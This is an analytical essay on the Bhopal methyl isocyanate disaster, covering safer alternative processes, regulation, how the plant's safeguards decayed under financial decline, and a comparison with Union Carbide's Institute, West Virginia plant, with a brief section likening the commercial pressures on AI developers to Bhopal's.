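DuPont's process produced MIC as a gas mixed with water, which would have destroyed it, so the plant fed it almost immediately into the next reaction. DuPont stored none and had only a few pounds in the process at any one time, roughly one ten-thousandth of what Tank 610 held.

DuPont had earlier work to build on. A US patent on this kind of reaction dates from September 1984, three months before the disaster. Union Carbide also had an alternative. The National Research Council's timeline of the Institute plant includes a 1985 company report on a solid compound of MIC and sodium bisulfite. Chemists had first described the compound in 1976 and had shown that it could replace liquid MIC in making carbaryl. Producing the solid would still have required making MIC, but the plant could have stored it in a form that does not boil on a hot day. DuPont's quick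 change suggests that the lack of a reason to switch had been at least as big an obstacle as the chemistry.

Rhône-Poulenc, the French company that bought the Institute plant in 1986, considered putting a small MIC generator beside each of its pesticide units. It expected each unit to hold no more than 300 pounds of MIC. In 1991 it designed a plant that would send a safer chemical to each unit and turn it into MIC there, but it never built the plant. One objection was that an accident could start at any of the four generators. The design still looks worthwhile for the neighbours, since each generator would have held less than a five-hundredth of the central stock.

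### What the alternatives would have cost

The National Research Council reviewed a comparison by the German company Bayer, which later owned the plant, of five ways to make MIC. DuPont's process and the existing one both had low running costs, but switching to DuPont's would have meant paying for new equipment, a licence and research to adapt the process to the site. The other three methods cost more to run. One of them, which starts from sodium cyanate, would have produced about 1.5 kg of solid waste for every kilogram of MIC. Another needed an ingredient that was hard to get in the United States, although Bayer had used that method in Germany for three decades. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* (Castleman, 2016) reports that large German and Japanese chemical companies would not store MIC in large tanks.

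Purity was a more serious problem, at least for aldicarb, a pesticide much more toxic to people than carbaryl. The manufacturer bound aldicarb to grains of gypsum to keep down the dust. Impure MIC could spoil the coating and expose farm workers to more of the pesticide. DuPont's process produced a lot of impurities at startup, and purifying the MIC would have meant storing some. A change that protected the plant's neighbours could therefore have put its customers at greater risk.

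The council concluded in its summary, published by National Academies Press, that no method was best in every category of cost and benefit. One method could still be better overall, but judging that requires someone to decide how much extra waste water counts against a gas cloud that could kill thousands. The council did not attempt this in full, partly because a proper study of even one alternative usually costs millions of dollars. Bayer's comparison table was little help, since it left out the amount of MIC each method would keep on site and the risk of a release into the community.

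### Product rules and plant rules

Another major drawback of every alternative, according to Bayer, was that the EPA would have had to approve the pesticide again, because a new way of making MIC could change the impurities in the finished product. The review could take long enough for the pesticide to miss a growing season and for farmers to buy something else. The EPA has good reason to check what ends up on food, but requiring a new approval also made it harder to protect the plant's neighbours from MIC.

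Pesticide reviews deal mainly with the effects of using the product. When the EPA (2022) proposed new restrictions on carbaryl, it considered exposure from crops, turf, rangeland and homes. Safety rules for chemical plants depend on how much of a chemical is on site. According to NOAA, the threshold for MIC is 250 pounds under the US workplace regulator's process safety standard and 10,000 pounds under the EPA's accident prevention rules. Tank 610 held about nine times the higher threshold. Carbaryl has no threshold under the process safety standard.

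The European Union separates the two kinds of rule more explicitly. Under REACH, its main law on chemicals, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must normally register it and provide data on its hazards. If an intermediate stays on the site where it is made, under strictly controlled conditions, the company must still register it but can submit the information it already has instead of running new tests. If the intermediate never leaves the production equipment, REACH does not apply to it. Storage tanks do not count as production equipment, so MIC in a tank would need a registration, while MIC in a process like DuPont's would not.

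Lighter duties are reasonable in a law that mostly covers everyday exposure, because few people are exposed to a chemical kept in sealed equipment. But they would be a poor guide to the danger of an accident, when the controls have failed. REACH also measures quantity in tonnes per year, and a plant like DuPont's can make a lot of MIC in a year while holding almost none at any one time. The EU therefore has a separate law, the Seveso Directive, for sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances.

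This division of work can still leave doctors with less information when an intermediate escapes, if the company did not have to run new toxicity tests on it.

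## How did the Bhopal plant lose its safeguards?

Union Carbide India Limited (UCIL), the American company's subsidiary, started up the MIC unit at Bhopal in February 1980, less than five years before the disaster. Some of the most dangerous habits at the plant began while it was still expected to stay open, so the spending cuts that many accounts blame for the state of the safeguards are only part of the explanation. Managers made those cuts because the plant was losing money, and they explain much of what happened in 1984.

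### Losses and accidents

UCIL built the MIC unit for a market that was already shrinking. Since 1969 it had run a simple and successful business at Bhopal, diluting pesticide concentrates and packing them for farmers. In 1975 the government licensed it to make up to 5,000 tons of carbaryl a year. But demand for its pesticides fell sharply after 1977 because farmers were switching to cheaper local products, according to Peterson's *Bhopal Plant Disaster* (2008). Shrivastava counts more than 300 small competitors in *Long-term recovery from the Bhopal crisis*, and adds that bad weather and poor harvests cut sales further in the early 1980s. According to Ayres and Rohatgi, the plant made only about 1,000 tonnes of MIC a year even at its peak. That is enough for roughly 3,500 tonnes of carbaryl.

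The plant also failed to make its own 1-naphthol, the other main ingredient. The first naphthol unit broke down soon after its completion in 1978. UCIL spent $2 million rebuilding it, and it broke down again in 1981. The plant had to import naphthol from Union Carbide, which suggested in 1981 that the plant import MIC as well. The Indian government had approved the project to get local production, so it refused and ordered naphthol imports to stop by January 1985.

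The table shows the business alongside the safety record. Most of the accident entries come from a list in *Paying for Bhopal* (Mokhiber, 1985), an article that argues for prosecuting the company.

| Year | Business | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1980 | MIC production starts | Workers soon begin moving MIC without the pumps designed for it |
| 1981 | Small profit; the rebuilt naphthol unit fails | A phosgene leak kills a plant operator, Mohammed Ashraf, in December |
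| 1982 | Losses begin; talks start about the plant's future | A January leak injures at least 25 people; American auditors visit in May; an October MIC leak injures four workers and reaches the neighbours |
| 1983 | Losses continue | Two more leaks |
| 1984 | UCIL accepts a plan to sell; no Indian buyer appears | Refrigeration, scrubber and flare are all out of use by December |

Sources disagree about how much the plant was producing by the end. Peterson puts output at about a fifth of capacity in autumn 1984, while Ayres and Rohatgi put it at barely half. According to a management case study, *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, the company then planned to dismantle the factory and ship it to another country, and finished negotiating the move by the end of November, a few days before the disaster.

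As the plant's prospects worsened, the managers and supervisors whom Union Carbide had trained in West Virginia left for better jobs, and less skilled people replaced them. Union Carbide recommended three supervisors and 12 workers per shift in the MIC unit, but UCIL cut this to one supervisor and six workers. *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities for Preventing Chemical Disasters* (Eckerman and Børsen, 2018) reports that the supervisor on duty on 2 December had come from another unit and did not know the MIC plant well.

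Low output may have justified the smaller crew for running the reactors, but the amount of MIC in storage, and so the danger, did not fall with sales. UCIL made about 62 tons in its last production run, intending to turn it into carbaryl a ton at a time. After Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's assassination on 31 October, riots broke out in Bhopal and the city imposed a curfew for several weeks. The evening and night shifts had trouble getting to work, so the MIC stayed in the tanks longer than planned.

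### The 1982 audit

In May 1982 three experts from Union Carbide in the United States inspected the plant. In a report quoted by Mokhiber, they warned of a "serious potential for sizeable releases of toxic materials". They listed 61 hazards, 30 of them major, and criticised the maintenance, the training and the high turnover of staff. They found that workers were cleaning filters without first inserting slip blinds. Valves often leaked, one of them so badly that MIC escaped even after workers had emptied the pipe above it. They also thought that material from the scrubber could get into an MIC tank.

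Yet the team reported finding no "situations involving imminent danger or requiring immediate correction". The auditors may have seen no contradiction, since a plant can have serious hazards without being about to fail. But the sentence gave a manager short of money a good reason to wait.

It is still unclear how much UCIL fixed. The works manager, J. Mukund, told The Times of India that the plant had made every improvement in the report, while union activists said it had made none. Ayres and Rohatgi call Mukund's view "much too optimistic". They seem to be right about slip blinds at least, because the worker who was washing pipes on the night of the disaster said nobody had inserted one. Union Carbide audited its American and European plants every year but its other plants only every two years, so its own experts had fewer chances to find out whether UCIL had made the improvements.

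### From cheaper steel to a water hose

In a December 2024 article, Bloch and Vaughen trace the water's route into the tank back to the steel chosen for the vent pipes before the plant opened. Union Carbide's design standard, they explain, required stainless steel wherever MIC might go, because rust turns MIC into solid trimer, which blocks pipes and valves. The tanks were stainless steel, but UCIL used carbon steel, which is cheaper and rusts, for the vent pipes and their valves.

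The engineers had a reason to think the cheaper steel pipes were safe. Nitrogen flowed continuously through each tank to keep air away from the flammable vapour, then left through an open vent valve and along the vent pipe to the scrubber. While it flowed, it kept moist air out of the pipe, so the steel would not rust. The plant had 450 cylinders of nitrogen in reserve and an alarm for low pressure. But the nitrogen, which was meant to prevent fires, now also had to prevent rust, so the pipes were safe only while it kept flowing.

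The next problem was the pump meant to send MIC from the tank to the carbaryl unit. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lessons Learned Database* describes it as unreliable. Soon after production started, workers began to use nitrogen pressure instead. They shut the vent valve and let the tank pressure rise from about 1.1 bar to about 2 bar, which pushed the MIC out. In *Learning from Bhopal*, Bloch and Jung (2012) found no record that anyone at the plant had ever used the transfer pumps. They call the new method inherently safer in one respect, because it avoided the risk of a running pump spraying MIC on people nearby.

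Shutting the vent valve stopped the flow of nitrogen through the vent pipe. Air drifted back in through the scrubber, which was open to the atmosphere, and the carbon steel pipe rusted. Whenever workers refilled the tank, MIC vapour passed into the rusty pipe and left trimer behind, and the valve became dirty. The old method could better tolerate a dirty valve, because the valve normally stood open and a leak through it did not matter. With the new method, the valve had to shut tightly, or the tank would not hold pressure and the carbaryl unit would get no MIC.

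After the change, workers regularly had to wash the trimer out with water, so the safety of the tank depended on them closing off the right pipes every time. The Indian scientists who investigated in 1985 found that staff had come to accept both the blockages and the washing as routine. Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *It Happened 40 Years Ago*, call this "normalization of deviation", in which people repeat a departure from the design until it becomes the ordinary way to work.

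Bloch and Vaughen inferred the last step in their reconstruction, the attempt to flush tank 610's vent valve. The earlier steps have better support, including Union Carbide's reports and the Indian scientists' findings. Those steps matter even if the official Indian explanation is correct, because rust, trimer and leaking valves would still help explain why workers were washing pipes and why the water got through.

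### Which failures came from the decline?

UCIL chose the steel before the plant had lost any money, so the losses can't explain that choice. It was trying to save money, as almost every company does when it builds a factory. The size of the tanks was also decided early. Edward Munoz, a former managing director of UCIL, said in a sworn statement that in the early 1970s UCIL had wanted to keep only token amounts of MIC, preferably in small containers, but Union Carbide's engineers had insisted on large tanks. Workers stopped using the transfer pumps in about 1980, when the plant was new and had not yet begun to lose money.

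The smaller crews, lost expertise and poor maintenance fit the decline much better, as does the state of the scrubber and the flare in the last six weeks. However, UCIL put the scrubber on standby because it had stopped making MIC, not simply to save money. The managers apparently assumed that the danger had ended when production stopped, even though more than 60 tons of MIC remained in the tanks.

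The reason for shutting down the refrigeration is less clear, because sources give two dates for it. Union Carbide's investigators said June 1984. Ayres and Rohatgi think it was done to save electricity, and Peterson says that staff drained the refrigerant for use elsewhere in the plant. If so, it was a cut made by a failing business. Bloch and Jung give 12 January 1982. In their account, the pump that circulated MIC through the cooling system had a leaking seal, which staff replaced with a ceramic one that resisted clogging but was brittle. The new seal shattered on 9 January, and the leak sent about 25 workers to hospital. (Mokhiber lists a leak that month with 28 victims, but says the gas was phosgene.) Three days later UCIL announced it was shutting the refrigeration down. On this account UCIL was protecting its workers from the pump, but the shutdown made a much larger accident more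 likely.

Bloch and Jung take the January date from a petition by Indian prosecutors, who were trying to restore more serious charges against UCIL's managers. The Hindu's *CBI curative plea in Bhopal case 'fallacious', rules Supreme Court* (2011) reports that the court dismissed the petition and found no satisfactory explanation for the prosecutors' 14-year delay. A prosecutor's petition is weaker evidence than a logbook, though the dismissal does not make the date wrong. Both dates could be partly right if the system ran on and off after 1982 and lost its refrigerant in 1984. June 1984 is the safer date for the final shutdown, because Union Carbide admitted to it and had little to gain by doing so.

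### Rasmussen's model of drift

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a general explanation for accidents like this in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He describes all the ways of doing a job as a space with three limits. Beyond the first, the organisation goes bankrupt. Beyond the second, staff have more work than they can manage, and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and workers look for easier methods to avoid overload. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the third limit. Safety campaigns counter them, but only for as long as someone keeps the campaigns up.

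Extra safeguards can make the drift harder to notice. If a plant has four layers of protection and one fails, production continues with no visible effect. Each person's margin of safety then depends on what others have done to the other layers, which that person may not know. Rasmussen concluded that such safeguards tend to decay when pressure to cut costs dominates, until ordinary behaviour sets off an accident. He thought that if that trigger had been prevented, something else would usually have set off the accident later.

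Rasmussen named Bhopal as an example, and much of the record fits. Several people changed the plant in small steps, for different reasons, and most of the steps looked sensible to whoever took them. For example, production did not suffer when staff disconnected the temperature alarm.

But the danger at Bhopal was already visible. One man had died, leaks had injured dozens of people, and the company's own auditors had documented the hazards. The union distributed 6,000 posters, a union leader went on hunger strike at the factory gate, and the journalist Rajkumar Keswani warned of a disaster in the local press. Rasmussen's main remedy was to make the limits of safe operation visible to the people working near them. Many of those people at Bhopal could see the limits but lacked the power to make anyone else respect them.

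The economic side of the model also fits imperfectly. It describes an organisation trying to stay in business, whereas by late 1984 UCIL was closing the plant. A manager who expects to run a factory for another ten years has some reason to repair its flare, if only to avoid an expensive accident, but much less reason when the factory has a month left. If no water had got in on 2 December, another trigger might not have done the same damage later, because the staff were about to use up the MIC. Bloch and Vaughen's account fits Rasmussen's model better on this point, because they think the staff could not empty tank 610 without first cleaning its valve, which made it difficult to finish the job safely.

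A later computer simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift he described. This shows that his model is coherent, but not how often real plants behave this way. Measuring that would require comparing many loss-making plants with profitable ones, including plants that never had a disaster. Investigators who start from an accident will nearly always find some cost-cutting before it.

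### Union Carbide and the Indian authorities

Union Carbide argued that UCIL ran the plant and was responsible for its condition. Ayres and Rohatgi are fairly sympathetic to this argument. They say that no large company manages a distant factory in detail, and that there were no American advisers at Bhopal after 1982. UCIL's board had no technical experts. They think Union Carbide almost certainly pressed UCIL to reduce the plant's losses, but that Union Carbide's top managers probably didn't specify how.

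This is plausible for the day-to-day cuts, but Union Carbide can't as easily deny responsibility for the rest. It owned 50.9% of UCIL, and if Munoz is right, it imposed the large tanks. It had also known about the leaking valves and missing slip blinds since 1982. A parent company that demands savings from a plant with 61 known hazards has a duty to find out where the savings come from. Union Carbide's best point is that in 1981 it offered to supply MIC from abroad, which would have made the MIC unit unnecessary. The plant would still have stored some MIC, though perhaps in drums, which Ayres and Rohatgi consider much safer than the tanks.

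The government that refused those imports also owned part of UCIL, both directly and through banks it controlled. The state of Madhya Pradesh was supposed to inspect the plant, but its labour department had 15 inspectors for 8,000 factories. Each would have had to visit more than two factories every working day, travelling by bus or train. The inspectors reportedly considered UCIL's plant a model of safety compared with some of the others.

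Officials had a chance to move the plant away from people. Bhopal's 1975 plan set aside a district for hazardous industry about 15 miles from the centre, but the following year the state planning board classed UCIL's plant as "general industry" and let it expand where it was. Bhopal's population roughly tripled between the late 1960s and 1984, and many of the newcomers built huts on empty state land beside the factory. In April 1984 the state gave these squatters legal title to their plots. It wanted their votes, but it also wanted to protect them from people who posed as landlords and charged rent, and it no longer saw a realistic way to move them.

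Meanwhile, the national pesticide regulator was planning to withdraw its approval of carbaryl because of the hazards of using it, not those of making it.

In 2010 a court in Bhopal convicted former UCIL managers of criminal negligence and sentenced them to at most two years in prison. Rediff's *Court holds govt UC plant owner responsible for Bhopal tragedy* reports that the court also held Union Carbide, the Indian government and, "to some extent", the state government responsible for the scale of the disaster.

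### Do AI developers face similar pressure?

The leading AI companies have plenty of customers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). It made an operating loss of $567 million, or about 3% of revenue, which it blamed mainly on the price of short-term contracts for computing power. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares.

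A better reason for concern is that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can presumably afford it if revenue keeps growing fast, but growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, which would still be very high in almost any other industry. Such large commitments give a company a strong reason not to delay a product that would bring in money.

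Decline and rapid growth are likely to damage safety in different ways. In a declining business, skilled people leave and repairs no longer seem worth paying for. A growing business can pay for a large safety team but still give it too little time to test a model before a rival releases one. It also hires so quickly that many staff may not know why a precaution exists. Rasmussen's model covers both cases. He worried about competition and about technology changing faster than management and law, and he noted that American regulators typically took six to ten years to write detailed safety rules.

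AI developers today are probably more like the Bhopal plant in 1980 than in 1984. The workers who stopped using the pumps were trying to keep a new process running with equipment that did not work as designed, and their workaround defeated a safeguard they may not have known about. A fast-growing developer could easily do the same. If its revenue stalled while its spending commitments fell due, the later cuts at Bhopal would be the closer comparison.

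David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October 2026 and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson was well placed to judge, but his criticism does not identify a safeguard that has lapsed, and OpenAI's reply is just as general. The dispute resembles the one between Mukund and the union over the 1982 audit. An outsider could have settled that earlier dispute by walking round the plant with the list of hazards.

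To judge whether an AI developer's safeguards were eroding, an outsider would need dated records of how long each required test lasted and whether it finished before the company began to use or sell the model. Records could also show who approved exceptions to the company's rules, whether those exceptions expired, and whether staff had switched off monitoring alerts that went off too often. One rushed test would prove little, but it would be good evidence of erosion if tests got shorter and exceptions more common from one model to the next while the written policy stayed the same. Releases that the company had postponed at real cost would be evidence against erosion. The size of the safety budget would be a poor guide, since the Bhopal plant's owner had already paid for a scrubber, a flare and a refrigeration unit.

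## Was the sister plant in West Virginia safer?

Union Carbide modelled the Bhopal plant on one at Institute, a small community beside the Kanawha River in West Virginia. The company shut the MIC unit there as soon as it heard about the disaster. In March 1985 Jackson Browning, its vice-president for health, safety and environmental affairs, told reporters that "it can't happen here", according to *The Crime of Union Carbide 04* by the Bhopal Medical Appeal, a charity that provides medical care to survivors.

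Browning said that if water got into a tank at Institute, the MIC would react slowly because the staff always kept it below 5 °C. Within an hour an alarm would warn the operators, who would turn the refrigeration up to full and, if that failed, pump the liquid to the scrubber. Even if they could not pump it, the relief valve would stay shut for another three or four hours, and the scrubber and flare could destroy whatever gas came out. At Bhopal the relief valve opened about two hours after the water probably began to enter.

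### How the plants differed

The table compares Institute with Bhopal as it was in late 1984, except where it gives another date. "Company" marks Union Carbide's own claims, and "campaigners" marks figures from the Bhopal Medical Appeal. The production figures come from Ayres and Rohatgi, the pipe materials from Bloch and Vaughen, and the descriptions of the instruments from *Hazard Concerns* (2012), by the economic historian Tyabji. The West Virginia population figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Scores Hurt by Leaking Chemicals* and Coppock's *Communicating Corporate Disaster*.

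| | Institute | Bhopal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIC production | About 20,000 tonnes in 1980 (all Union Carbide's US output) | About 1,000 tonnes a year at its peak |
| Pipe material | Stainless steel throughout | Carbon steel in the tank vents |
| Temperature of stored MIC | Normally below 0 °C, never above 5 °C (company) | 15–20 °C, with the refrigeration off |
| Scrubber capacity | 27 tonnes an hour (campaigners, citing the company) | 8 tonnes an hour, or 9.5 (campaigners) |
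| Flare | Always in operation (campaigners) | Cut off, with a section of pipe missing |
| Instruments | Computerised alarms linking the main systems | Pneumatic controls and a manual safety system |
| Staffing | Up to 700 jobs depended on MIC | One supervisor and six workers per shift in the MIC unit |
| People nearby | 3,100 in Institute, about 250,000 in greater Charleston | No count, but officials later recorded about 555,000 injuries |

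Browning described the Institute plant to reassure Americans, and the campaigners use the same description to argue that Indians got a worse one, so neither had much reason to question it. The scrubber figure is the most important, because a scrubber that could handle 27 tonnes an hour could probably have coped with the release at Bhopal, which averaged 14 or 15 tonnes an hour. But Browning gave that figure (60,000 pounds an hour) as the top speed of the pump feeding the scrubber, while the campaigners treat it as the capacity of the scrubber itself. When he spoke, Union Carbide was also spending $5 million on the unit, partly to increase the amount of MIC it could destroy, according to the National Research Council. The table may therefore compare Bhopal with the Institute plant after Union Carbide had improved it in response to the disaster.

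The staffing figures are not comparable. The Los Angeles Times's figure of 700 is the number of people who might be laid off if Union Carbide stopped making MIC, so it covers far more people than a shift crew. *The Bhopal disaster 1984* (Eckerman, 2006) reports that managers at Bhopal cut the maintenance shifts from six to two. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent figures for Institute.

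Institute had better protection against a release than Bhopal, but it stored more MIC, so its worst possible release was larger. The National Research Council reports that before the 1990s the plant stored MIC in batches of 240,000 pounds, or about 109 tonnes, while all the tanks at Bhopal together held a little over 60 tonnes on the night of the disaster. Rhône-Poulenc later calculated that the plant's worst case was a loss of 115 tonnes from an underground tank. The gas could have threatened the lives of people up to nine miles away.

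### Did Union Carbide apply a double standard?

The Bhopal Medical Appeal argues that the parent company controlled both plants and that the differences between them prove "double safety standards". Broughton, whom the National Research Council quotes, also concluded that Bhopal's equipment and procedures were well below the standards at Institute. In a 2010 statement published by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, Union Carbide replied that UCIL had "detail designed, owned, operated and managed" the plant, as the Indian government required.

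Tyabji reports that Union Carbide's engineering division in West Virginia was responsible for the engineering decisions. It did the conceptual design, prepared the design report and operating manuals, appointed the project manager and trained the first operators. UCIL paid for this work and for the use of the technology. Both accounts could be true if the Americans decided what kind of plant to build and UCIL's engineers then "detail designed" it.

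Responsibility therefore differs from one safeguard to the next. The large tanks were part of the basic plan, because Union Carbide hoped to sell MIC to other companies in India and the rest of Asia, and its engineers could save work by copying the tanks at Institute. The designers chose pneumatic controls on the grounds that electronic parts were "not available" in India. Union Carbide had also built a more automated MIC unit at Institute by 1978, the year construction began at Bhopal, but left its improvements out of the Indian design. Bloch and Vaughen attribute the choice of cheaper steel, however, to UCIL's engineers. UCIL was also responsible for at least the details of the cuts in the 1980s.

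According to *Dow Chemical Company's Ownership of Union Carbide Corporation*, published by the campaign group Bhopal Medical Appeal, executives of other Union Carbide companies held most of the seats on UCIL's board. That would have given the parent company the power to insist on the Institute plant's standards, though it doesn't show that directors knew about a corroded flare pipe. In Union Carbide's defense, its current owner, Dow, cites a 2013 US appeals court ruling that the evidence did not make Union Carbide responsible for pollution at the Bhopal site. The ruling settles little here because the case did not concern the gas leak.

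The charge seems to describe the two plants accurately. The case against the parent company, Union Carbide, is strongest on the tanks and controls, which it chose, and on its failure to follow up its own 1982 audit. But the word "standard" makes Institute sound better than it was. Tyabji quotes a 1972 company memo saying that the first MIC unit there had run for only 448 days since late 1965, and that "almost every item in this unit has failed and been replaced". Browning's 18 years of safe operation therefore included long periods when the unit was not operating.

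### A warning three months before Bhopal

On 11 September 1984 Union Carbide's managers received the results of a safety survey of the MIC unit at Institute. The Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rethinking Bhopal* describes one of the survey's two major concerns. After distillation, MIC vapour passed through a condenser, where cooling water on the other side of a metal wall turned it back into liquid. If the wall leaked, water could run down with the MIC into a storage tank and start a runaway reaction. Water had got in this way before, with milder results.

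The surveyors also feared that the staff's response to such a reaction "would not be timely or effective enough" to save the tank, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waxman Hits Carbide on Leak Perils*. Henry Waxman, a California congressman, released the memo in 1985. He noted that the company's chief executive, Warren Anderson, had testified that he could not imagine such an accident.

Browning replied that the danger had never been imminent and that a "simple change in procedures" had removed it. Company officials called the survey an exercise in playing devil's advocate. They said they had not sent it to Bhopal because the plant there did not use the cooling system in question. The Los Angeles Times reported these answers in *Carbide Denies W. Virginia Plant Is a Threat*.

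Safety surveyors are supposed to consider the worst case, so the memo alone does not show that the Institute plant was about to explode. The reason for not sending it to Bhopal, that the plant there had a different cooling system, is much weaker. The difference might have ruled out one way for water to get in, but the managers at Bhopal would still have learned that the company's own experts thought water could destroy a tank before anyone responded. The reason also implies that Bhopal had the safer cooling system. Ayres and Rohatgi report that Union Carbide's manual for storing MIC called for coolants that did not react with it, such as chloroform. The National Research Council reports that Institute cooled its MIC tanks with a water-based brine until Rhône-Poulenc switched to chloroform in a project that ended in December 1994.

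Six months after the survey, Browning gave an account of what the operators would do that relied on an alarm, refrigeration and a pump. *Rethinking Bhopal* points out that in the Bhopal design, which came from Institute's blueprints, one circulation pump kept the refrigeration working and also moved MIC to the scrubber or the spare tank. If the pump stopped, the tank warmed up and set off the temperature alarm, and an alarm that was already sounding could not warn of a reaction. Institute may have had the same weakness, in which case a single pump failure could have disabled all three of Browning's safeguards.

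The EPA found records of 28 MIC leaks between 1980 and 1984 at Institute, the plant Union Carbide held up as its example. That is roughly one every two months. The EPA put the largest at 840 pounds. Browning said that someone had identified the wrong pipe when calculating this figure, and that the other 27 leaks were too small to report. An EPA spokesman agreed that they "were not the types of leaks" that occurred at Bhopal. The count isn't enough to tell which plant leaked more, because Institute handled about 20 times as much MIC and Bhopal's managers relied partly on workers' stinging eyes to detect leaks.

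### The leak of August 1985

Union Carbide restarted the MIC unit in May 1985. A spokesman said $5 million of new equipment had made "a safe unit safer". On 11 August, about 3,800 pounds of chemicals burst out of a different part of the plant.

The mixture included methylene chloride, a solvent, and some aldicarb oxime, which the plant combined with MIC to make aldicarb. According to Coppock, a faulty flow meter had let too much oxime into a reactor, so engineers laid a temporary pipe and pumped the solution into another reactor, unused since 1984, for storage. There the oxime began to break down, giving off heat and gas. Hospitals treated 134 people, none of whom died, and admitted 28 of them.

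A shift supervisor used a computer program to predict where the cloud would go. He did not know what had escaped, so he entered MIC, and the program showed the cloud staying inside the plant. The cloud drifted into a residential area and across the river to a shopping centre. The company called the county 11 minutes after the release, and some neighbours said they were already ill when they heard a siren. The plant doctor told hospitals that aldicarb oxime was a minor irritant, although Union Carbide had placed it in the company's most toxic category.

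The improvised change to the equipment, the unreliable instrument, the late warning and the doctors' poor information all resemble Bhopal. But the plant alarm sounded within a minute, ambulances came, and the substance was far less deadly than MIC. The $5 million had gone into preventing a repeat of Bhopal. According to Coppock, Union Carbide had moved aldicarb production to Institute that May so that it would no longer have to ship MIC to Georgia. (The National Research Council dates the move to 1976.) If Coppock is right, a sensible precaution against an MIC accident helped make this one possible.

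The leak led to a six-month inspection by the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In 1986 OSHA accused the company of 221 violations at Institute, 127 of them wilful, and proposed a penalty of $1,377,700, the largest in the agency's history. Union Carbide said that most of the charges concerned paperwork (The Christian Science Monitor, *Fines against Union Carbide may signal tougher Reagan policy*). The company settled for $408,500, which also covered 335 alleged violations at a second plant (Los Angeles Times, *Union Carbide to Pay $408,500 Fine to Settle Health, Safety Violations*, 1987). The settlement doesn't show how many of the charges were sound, but 221 charges are hard to reconcile with Browning's "very safe operation".

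### The explosion of August 2008

By 2008 Bayer owned the plant, which was the only American site that stored large quantities of MIC. Some of it was in an above-ground "day tank", which normally held about 17 tonnes. Staff refilled the tank every night to supply two pesticide units. One of them made methomyl, and an explosion there in 1993 had killed a worker within 250 feet of an MIC tank.

On 28 August 2008 a steel vessel in the methomyl unit exploded, killing two workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) gives the fullest account. The vessel, called a residue treater, broke down leftover methomyl in hot solvent so that the plant could burn the liquid as fuel. The reaction gives off heat, so the operators were supposed to fill the vessel partly with clean solvent and heat it before slowly adding the waste. Automatic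 devices called interlocks kept the feed valve shut until the vessel held enough heated solvent.

Bayer restarted the unit before engineers had finished checking either the newly installed vessel or the new computer control system. The operators had too little training on the new screens. Other equipment was failing, so methomyl that should have formed crystals stayed dissolved in the waste. The National Research Council puts the methomyl concentration at up to eight times the limit. A laboratory had measured it, but the staff had not looked at the results. The staff bypassed the interlocks and sent the waste into the vessel, which was empty and cold. The reaction ran away, produced gas faster than the vent could release it, and burst the vessel. Bayer was under pressure to hurry because demand for a pesticide made from methomyl was rising while stocks of methomyl were running low, not because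 the business was declining.

The day tank stood about 70 feet to the southwest. The 5,700-pound vessel flew northeast, tearing out pipes and a steel column. A steel mesh blanket around the tank protected it from smaller debris and from the heat of a fire that burned for more than four hours. But the Board calculated that the frame holding the blanket gave only marginal protection against an object as heavy as the vessel. If the vessel had hit the frame near the top of the tank, it might have torn open the vent pipe and released MIC.

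Nobody could have measured such a release properly, because the MIC detectors around the unit had been broken since May and Bayer had refilled the day tank without repairing them. After failing for about an hour to get clear information from the company, county officials told more than 40,000 people to stay indoors. Bayer then tried to withhold documents from the public under a law on port security. Its president later told Congress that the attempt was "motivated, in part, by a desire to prevent that public debate" about MIC.

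OSHA had already found some of the problems in 2005, when it cited the plant for poor hazard analyses. Bayer certified that it had corrected the analyses, but the Board found that OSHA never went back to check. Three weeks before the explosion, an internal memo still listed 48 unresolved safety items. This is uncomfortably like the 1982 audit at Bhopal, although this plant was in a rich country with two federal regulators.

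### The end of MIC storage

In a plan filed with the EPA in 2007, Bayer described its stock of MIC as "minimized as far as practicable". Two years later it announced that it would cut the stock by 80% and get rid of the day tank. It could do this without a new process because it was dropping methomyl as well as carbofuran, which the EPA no longer approved for use on food. In 2007 Bayer had apparently meant that the stock was as small as it could be without dropping any products.

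In January 2011 Bayer said it would stop making its last two MIC-based pesticides, aldicarb and carbaryl, by the middle of 2012, but it planned one more season of MIC production first. Residents sued to prevent the restart until regulators had inspected the plant, and a court ordered a delay. On 18 March Bayer abandoned the restart because the plant could no longer be ready for the growing season. Local people had campaigned against the MIC since 1984, and the 2008 explosion gave them new support. But the EPA's decisions on carbofuran and aldicarb, which concerned the risks of the pesticides themselves, had already removed much of Bayer's reason for making MIC.

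### What can two plants show?

The safety record alone is weak evidence that Institute was better run. Even a very dangerous plant, with a one-in-20 chance of disaster each year, would have about a 40% chance of getting through 18 years without one. By the end of 1984, Institute had been making MIC for about 19 years and Bhopal for about five. If both plants had the same yearly risk and one of them had a disaster in that time, there was roughly a one-in-five chance that it would be Bhopal.

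The physical differences are better evidence, because an engineer can work out what colder MIC, rust-free vents or a working scrubber would have done. If Union Carbide described Institute accurately, the Bhopal accident was considerably less likely there, and so the operator matters a great deal.

Luck also contributed to Institute's record, though no one can say how much. The mesh blanket was good engineering, but the vessel happened to fly in the direction it did by chance. The 1985 leak happened on a Sunday in August, when the college next to the plant was quiet. Institute also had fewer close neighbours than Bhopal, so the same cloud would probably have killed fewer people there even if the staff had made every mistake that UCIL's did. Two plants are too few to separate these causes, especially since the company improved the Institute plant in response to the Bhopal disaster.

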